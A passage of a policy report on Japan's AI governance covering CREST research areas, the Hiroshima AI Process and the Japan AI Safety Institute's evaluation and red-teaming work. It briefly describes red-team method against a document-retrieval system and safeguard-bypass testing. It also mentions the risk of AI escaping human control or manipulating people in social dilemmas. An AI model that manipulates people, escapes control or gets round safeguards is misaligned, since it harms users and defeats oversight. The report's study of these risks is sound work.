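The Cabinet also promises to review the AI Promotion Act "proactively and continuously", a commitment the first plan lacked. The headquarters will collect information on incidents and new technology so that ministries can check their own rules against it. The Cabinet has set no deadline and has not indicated whether it is considering fines. Still, the government probably sees some merit in the criticism, since 14 months after the law passed it is promising a review and talking about ensuring the law's effectiveness.

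The Cabinet Office will also lead a re-examination of the 2019 Social Principles, studying what form they should take in a society built around AI and which judgements people should keep for themselves. The Cabinet still cites the Social Principles as the goal of its own first principle, which is to promote innovation while reducing risk. Their ideal of AI as a tool that people do not depend on too much is easier to apply to a program that answers questions than to an agent that makes many decisions between human checks.

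### People and AI working together

Kiyoshi Izumi of the University of Tokyo supervises the CREST area on human-AI coexistence and collaboration. The concern behind it, according to MEXT's *Realization of a safe and comfortable society*, is that AIs interacting autonomously, each for its own purpose, may behave unexpectedly. In the 2025 call for proposals, Izumi also mentioned the risk that advanced AI could escape human control. No trusted AI project addresses that risk, so its appearance in a CREST call is a change.

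The call has three themes. The first is coexistence between people and AI. Applicants could study how the two reach a shared understanding, how to give AI rules of conduct and "common sense" so that it does not threaten anyone, or how to keep people who rely on AI from losing initiative and the habit of thinking. The second is cooperation between AIs, which includes platforms on which different kinds of AI can work together and ways to manage large groups of them without exposing private data. The third is groups of several people and several AIs, for example how they could deliberate together when the people have cognitive biases.

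JST gives more concrete examples in the call for the PRESTO area under the same objective. It suggests mechanisms by which people and AI learn from and monitor each other, so that the whole system stays reliable and safe, and ways to stop AIs from pressing ahead with discussions on their own and causing harm. In the 2026 version, JST mentions self-driving cars that each pursue their own best course but coordinate so that all of them obey traffic rules. Mutual monitoring does not appear in the CREST call, but JST says that the themes of the two areas overlap and that it expects more basic work from PRESTO.

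Izumi encouraged teams to include researchers from the humanities and social sciences from the start. Teams may change their goals at the interim review because AI progresses quickly. Both policies make sense given the experience of the trusted AI area.

The area received 79 applications in 2025. Izumi and the advisors interviewed 13 applicants and chose 6, according to JST's *2025 年度 戦略的創造研究推進事業（CREST） 新規採択課題・総括総評*. Each team could ask for up to 300 million yen in direct costs, the same cap as in the trusted AI area.

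One of the six is Kazunori Terada of Gifu University, who works on theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want. His project aims to give AI this ability, with guarantees of reliability and safety, and to use it to resolve real-world dilemmas. In a typical social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if they all do. An AI that understood what each side expected of the other might help them cooperate. It might also be good at manipulating them, so the guarantees are important.

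Tetsunari Inamura of Tamagawa University leads a project on "self-mirroring twins", artificial counterparts that reflect a person's own behaviour. The twins are meant to lead the people who live with them to change how they act and take more initiative. JST's *Creating a Proactive Society through Behavior Transformation in Co-living with Self-Mirroring Twins* lists the roboticist Minoru Asada and the philosopher Makoto Kureha among the collaborators, which is the kind of mixture Izumi asked for. A system designed to change people's behaviour raises the question of who decides which changes are good.

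Daisuke Bekki of Ochanomizu University is combining several language sciences to create a feedback loop between people and large language models. The other three projects are about trust in social AI, the design of regional systems, and non-verbal communication between people and AI. None of the six titles mentions keeping control of advanced AI or monitoring large groups of agents, though Izumi included both control and the management of such groups in the call. Later rounds could add projects on these topics. For 2026, JST also opened the area to joint French-Japanese proposals. The trusted AI area had funded none under the same arrangement.

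### AI that can cope with the physical world

Tetsuya Ogata of Waseda University, who also chairs the AI Robot Association, supervises the area on intelligent systems for real environments. Ogata observes that generative AI has rapidly changed intellectual work but has spread far less in the physical world. In its objective, MEXT gives some technical reasons for this: foundation models use resources inefficiently, struggle with unexpected changes around them, and are poor at learning actively.

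MEXT therefore set three targets for researchers. The first is to develop AI models that learn through interaction between an AI and its body, as an infant learns by moving and touching things. The second is to join intelligence and body closely enough for a machine to react in real time, for instance by letting a robot's hand or foot do some of its own prediction. The third is to develop networks that keep a machine working when some of its sensors or processors fail.

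Ogata's area drew 62 applications. Ogata and eight advisors interviewed 12 applicants and selected 5, according to JST. They favoured proposals that identified a fundamental problem with current physical AI and with robot foundation models, which are general-purpose models for controlling robots. Applicants also had to be clear about the environment in which they would use the results.

Koh Hosoda of Kyoto University studies how intelligence can arise from a soft body. A rigid robot hand needs precise calculations to grip an egg, but a soft one moulds to the shell, so its software has less to calculate. Ho Anhvan of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology works on the same problem using AI-driven touch and proximity sensing for robots of many different shapes.

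Genki Kanda of the Institute of Science Tokyo is developing a "living laboratory" in which AI can carry out drug discovery research. The project would fit equally well under AI for Science, since AI in a laboratory has to propose experiments as well as handle real samples and equipment.

### Which came first

MEXT published both objectives on 28 February 2025, about three months before the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, nearly ten months before the first AI Basic Plan and more than sixteen months before the second. The plans therefore cannot have led to the two areas. The objectives and the Act may still have common origins, since officials were preparing them at the same time.

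MEXT cites two Cabinet decisions in support of the objective behind Ogata's area. One is the 2024 revision of the action plan for a "new form of capitalism", the government's economic programme, which includes a line on speeding up work on AI robots to relieve labour shortages. The other is the sixth STI Basic Plan, in a passage that only lists AI among many fields with national strategies. MEXT does not cite the Social Principles or AI Strategy 2019 here, though it did for trusted AI.

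For the research side, MEXT drew on a proposal about robots that adapt to open environments, which JST's think tank CRDS published in August 2022. In December 2024 MEXT and JST held a joint workshop with experts from universities and industry, and a month later CRDS held one on "physical AI systems". JST's analysts were therefore working on this subject before the Cabinet made physical AI a national priority at the end of 2025.

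Izumi's area was also early, as its 2025 call described unpredictable interactions among AIs more than a year before the Cabinet warned of chains of malfunctions among agents.

The plans could still affect CREST from now on, but their texts offer few direct routes. The English versions of both plans never mention JST or CREST. In the second, the Cabinet Office names the ministries responsible for each measure, and those that MEXT handles alone or leads are mostly about research conditions and education:

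- support for researchers who use AI, and for AI for Science in general
- the successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, and shared computing resources
- the management of research data
- education suited to the AI era, including the liberal arts

The Cabinet Office leads research on physical AI, with MEXT in a supporting role. It also leads the work on how people and AI should divide tasks, for which the plan does not name MEXT. So neither of the 2025 areas corresponds to a measure that MEXT leads.

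The measure closest to CREST is in the second plan, where the Cabinet assigned it to MEXT alone. MEXT is to help researchers take up AI-driven research and to prepare "staged and continuous support" for promising work. This support closely resembles the gradual, nurturing approach that the seventh STI Basic Plan prescribes for CREST. However, the measure concerns how MEXT distributes funding, and it is meant for research that uses AI. In the first plan, MEXT's task on AI for Science included "basic research on AI", but the corresponding measure in the second plan omits those words.

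The fiscal 2026 objectives were the first that MEXT set after the Act and the first plan. JST lists the five it received: unexplored quantum science, very long-lasting materials, digital space-time extension, extended senses and cognition, and the interaction of living things with their environment. None of the titles mentions AI, although JST chose a supervisor from an AI research centre for the CREST area on digital space-time extension. The lack of AI in the titles is only weak evidence that the plan had no influence, because MEXT published the list two months after the Cabinet adopted the plan, when most of the preparation must have been complete. The objectives for fiscal 2027, due in early 2027 if MEXT keeps to its usual timetable, will be a fairer test of the plan's influence.

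## The Hiroshima AI Process and the Japan AI Safety Institute

Japan relies on guidance instead of fines in its AI policy, both abroad and at home. Its main international project is the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries agreed on voluntary rules for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) works out how to test whether AI systems are safe. Both are concerned with trustworthy AI, as CREST is, but they developed under ministries other than CREST's.

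### From a summit to a code of conduct

G7 leaders launched the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT appeared. They told their ministers to work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI to discuss generative AI by the end of the year. The topics included copyright, transparency and disinformation.

The OECD contributed a report on the opportunities and risks of generative AI in September. On 30 October the leaders issued a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct, both for organisations developing advanced AI. They cover the same 11 points, and the code adds practical detail. Developers should:

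- find and reduce risks before and after release, including through outside testing
- watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and share what they learn
- publish what their systems can and cannot do, along with their policies for managing risk
- protect their systems against theft and attack, and label AI-generated content where this is technically feasible
- support safety research, technical standards and work on problems such as climate change and health
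- protect personal data and intellectual property

The G7 gave the most advanced foundation models and generative systems as examples of "advanced" AI but set no threshold, such as an amount of computing power, so developers have some room to decide whether the code applies to them.

In December 2023 the G7 combined the OECD report, the principles, the code and a programme of joint projects into the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. The G7 also extended each principle to everyone who deals with advanced AI, as far as it is relevant to them, and added a twelfth principle on responsible use.

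Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, launched the Friends Group in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, to bring in countries outside the G7. Members support the aims of the process but take on no legal duties. In the second AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office wants to work more closely with Southeast Asia and other parts of the Global South through the group.

### What a participating company has to do

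Until February 2025, a company could endorse the code without showing what it had done to follow it. That month, the OECD opened a reporting framework, a questionnaire based on the code. A company describes how it identifies and manages risks, secures its systems, handles incidents, informs the public and labels AI-generated content. It also reports on its safety research and work for the public good. The OECD publishes the answers and expects companies to update them every year.

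The first 20 reports came out in April 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did Japanese companies including Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Japan was well represented, although most of its companies were not building models as capable as the American developers' models.

The framework has no penalties, and a company that breaks the code, or never reports at all, mainly risks criticism. The OECD does not audit the answers, so a reader who wants to know whether a model is safe learns mostly what its developer chose to write. Customers and researchers can still compare one company's answers with another's and with what the company later does. In some countries, a false answer might also create problems under consumer or securities law.

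### The AI Guidelines for Business

Japan brought the Hiroshima AI Process into its domestic policy within months. In April 2024 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry merged their earlier guidance into the AI Guidelines for Business. The guidelines address companies that develop AI, companies that provide it in products and services, and companies that use it in their work.

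Most of the guidelines' general principles, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, come from the Social Principles of 2019. A separate part on advanced AI reproduces the 12 Hiroshima principles. Under the guidelines, developers of advanced AI systems should follow these principles and the code of conduct, while providers and users should follow the principles where relevant. Like the code, the guidelines are voluntary, so the ministries could adopt the G7's text without seeking the Diet's approval.

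AISI's first guides covered how to check a system for safety, which anyone following this advice needs to know.

### How AISI began

Kishida announced the institute in December 2023, after Britain and the United States had set up theirs, and it opened on 14 February 2024 (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). Its tasks are to study safety evaluation and possible standards for it, work out how to carry out evaluations, and cooperate with similar bodies abroad. Its director, Akiko Murakami, holds the post part-time.

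AISI's secretariat is at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which belongs to the economy ministry. Several other ministries, including MEXT, help coordinate its work, as do research institutes such as RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. These institutes all employ people who supervise or carry out research for JST.

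One of the two guides the institute published in September 2024 explains what to evaluate. It turns the principles of human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency in the AI Guidelines for Business into ten points to check, including harmful output, robustness, explainability and data quality. The institute also worked with the US standards agency NIST to map the Japanese guidelines onto the American framework for managing AI risk, so that a company following one can see how much of the other it already covers.

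The second guide is about red teaming, in which testers examine a system's defences from an attacker's point of view. A March 2025 revision includes a worked example on a system that looks up documents and uses them in its answers. Testers first write risk scenarios, such as the system revealing confidential information, and then attack scenarios that could cause them. They carry out the attacks and report the results. The example helps companies that have never done red teaming, but it covers only text. Attacks hidden in images or sound need separate methods.

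### Testing in several languages

AISI belongs to an international network of similar institutes. The network met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has since run joint tests, in which members evaluate the same models and compare their findings.

In the second exercise, led by Singapore, the institutes gave two open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) harmful requests in ten languages, including Japanese and Korean. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Both an AI model and human reviewers rated the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI reviewer varied by language and type of harm. A developer who tests only in English, or relies only on another model to rate the answers, could therefore miss failures that Japanese users would encounter.

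JAI-Trust is AISI's project to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. Nearly 500 people attended an event on the project in May 2026, in person or online. Eight groups are working on bias, risks from conversations with AI, false information, problems specific to certain fields, ways to bypass safeguards, data leaks, agents and security.

AISI has also measured how well models can develop code for cyberattacks. According to 春夏冬, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 out of 16 points and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. AISI called the open-weight model's ability "limited", which is mildly reassuring because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. However, an average is not ideal for judging this danger, since an attacker can try many times and may need only one success.

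Other working groups test AI in particular industries. AISI's programme began in March 2025 and has focused on healthcare, robotics, education and geographic AI since it was revised in October 2026. One group studies conformity assessment, the checking of a product or organisation against set requirements. According to Japan AISI's *2025年度 適合性評価SWG 活動報告書の公開*, the group's test case in fiscal 2025 was teams of people and machines. The group looked at the AI system, the service and organisation around it, and how people and the system interact. A system that passes its own tests can still fail in use if, for example, its operators trust it too much.

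### Plans for a larger institute

AISI had about 30 staff at the end of 2025. That December, Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that the government had proposed to double this number "immediately" in a draft of the first AI Basic Plan. Britain's institute, by comparison, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

It is unclear how far the expansion has gone. In the second plan, of July 2026, the Cabinet says it has strengthened AISI's functions, then calls for strengthening them "fundamentally". It promises to recruit more technical specialists and prepare better evaluation facilities, but gives neither a current headcount nor a new target. Presumably the government still considered the institute too small seven months after the draft.

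The new tasks would be demanding even for a much larger staff. The Cabinet wants AISI to write safety guidelines that also cover agents, and to evaluate frontier models (the most capable ones) for threats to national security. It also wants the institute to collect and share information on vulnerabilities and incidents from around the world, help draft international standards, and be able to share information quickly in a crisis.

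Under a separate measure on cyber defence, AISI will assess models' cybersecurity capabilities. The government also plans to use frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own critical systems. Attackers and defenders use the same skills, so tests of those skills could inform both efforts.

Perhaps the most important change is the mechanism the Cabinet wants for connecting AISI's evaluations to the rules, guidelines and operations of the relevant ministries. If AISI found that a widely used model leaked customer data, for instance, the financial regulator could change its advice to banks. Until now, AISI's guides have mainly helped companies that chose to use them. The new mechanism could give AISI's findings some force without giving the institute any powers, but the Cabinet Office does not explain how a ministry would have to respond.

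AISI will also need access to the models. It signed memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and with OpenAI in May 2026. Both are voluntary, and the AI Promotion Act does not require developers to let AISI test models before release.

### Korea and the G7

AISI's foreign partners were at first mainly British and American. In January 2026, AISI and the Cabinet Office hosted an international meeting for safety institutes, large technology companies and startups, as announced in Japan AISI's *Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI 開催のお知らせ*. The following month, officials from the Japanese and South Korean foreign ministries met in Tokyo for their first working-level talks on AI, according to the South Korean ministry's *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries’ AI Working Level Meeting Held* (2026).

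The two countries' safety institutes then held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, attended by 30 people. On the first day, the Korean side presented its policy research and model evaluations, and the Japanese side presented its work on healthcare, robotics, conformity assessment and data. On the second day, the Japanese researchers explained JAI-Trust, and both sides discussed how to test models across languages and cultures. The Korean side also presented red teaming for models that handle images and sound, which the worked example in Japan's guide does not cover.

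The institutes announced no agreement or joint project, so the workshop was at most a first step. Starting with Korea still made sense, because Japan and Korea both depend heavily on models that foreign companies train mostly on English text.

The G7's digital ministers continued work on the subject at an online meeting on 20 October, and the chair issued a statement on the security of frontier AI. One option is to set up a high-level expert group, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

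### Did Japan sign the Paris declaration?

On 9 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined an online meeting on AI security hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. She named cyberattacks and loss of control among the new dangers of the most advanced AI, and argued that countries must address them together because the effects cross borders. She also repeated Japan's aim of hosting an AI summit soon (Jiji Press, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, 2026).

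The meeting produced a declaration, published in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the Hiroshima process as part of the groundwork. Signatories promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and improve the reporting of serious incidents. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training.

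Reports conflict on whether Japan endorsed the Paris Call. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Takaichi did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six signatory countries, not including Japan. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the same six and notes that the declaration was still open to new endorsements.

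However, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published a day after the Canadian statement, lists nine governments, adding Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. Like the French version, it makes "verification" a priority. The Canadian statement does not include that word, so the Dutch text is probably the later version.

Japan therefore most likely signed, and reports that it did not are probably based on the first list. A statement from the Japanese government would be better evidence, particularly as the lists also disagree about the Tokyo company Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. But there is no good reason to think Japan refused.

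### The argument over voluntary rules

The best reason for voluntary rules is that countries with very different laws can accept them. A treaty with penalties would require some governments to change their laws first, and others would stay out. Under the Hiroshima process, governments agreed on a code within six months, and a company can describe its practices once for readers in many countries. Shared terms and tests also make it easier to write binding rules later if governments want them.

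In the second plan, the Cabinet also argues that AI develops too fast for government systems alone to make it trustworthy, and that companies and other organisations have to help.

Critics doubt that promises are enough when companies compete. A developer that delays a release for further tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris declaration "lacks teeth", as Stanciuc reported, and the companies that signed it did not agree on shared limits for risk. The same objection applies to the Hiroshima code, which largely lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

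Japan's shortage of technical staff is arguably a more immediate problem than its lack of fines. A regulator cannot punish a dangerous release unless someone can show that it was dangerous, and AISI has had few people to do that. Evaluators without legal powers can still warn ministries and the public. But if AISI becomes good at finding problems, the weakness of voluntary rules will be more obvious.

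### Links to CREST

Researchers in CREST's Trusted AI area and evaluators at AISI work on many of the same problems. The 2020 CREST call and AISI's evaluation guide both cover explainability, fairness and robustness. AISI's study of human-machine teams is close to Izumi's CREST area on human-AI collaboration, and its robotics work is close to Ogata's area on AI for the physical world. Both organizations draw on the same Social Principles and international research, so this overlap is not evidence of cooperation.

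The most specific connection between CREST and AISI is through the National Institute of Informatics. Satoshi Sekine, who gave the main presentation on JAI-Trust in May 2026, belongs to both the institute and AISI. Akiko Aizawa and Seiji Yamada of CREST's trusted AI area also work at the institute. They could easily exchange ideas with him, but a shared employer does not show that AISI has adopted a CREST method or that a CREST team designed its research to meet AISI's needs.

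The second AI Basic Plan does little to create such a link. The Cabinet made the Cabinet Office, the communications ministry and the economy ministry responsible for strengthening AISI, together with unnamed "relevant ministries". MEXT may be one of these, but it has no stated responsibility for the work. So if AISI needs a better way to test agents, MEXT has no explicit duty to make this a CREST objective.

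The Cabinet gave MEXT some related work. The ministry will help develop platforms and testbeds for evaluating the performance and trustworthiness of AI, and it is one of many bodies responsible for the cyber defence measure that includes AISI's evaluations. It will also support technology for identifying AI-generated content and for controlling AI, which the Cabinet expects to improve Japan's ability to evaluate AI. CREST has funded research in this field, since JST included detecting fakes in its call on trusted AI.

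The testbeds are probably the most promising route. CREST teams produce methods and software, which they often test on their own data, while AISI needs methods that work reliably on other people's systems. A shared testbed would let researchers try their methods on realistic cases and let AISI see which ones work reliably. The plan puts the Cabinet Office in charge of building the testbeds and does not mention the teams JST already funds.
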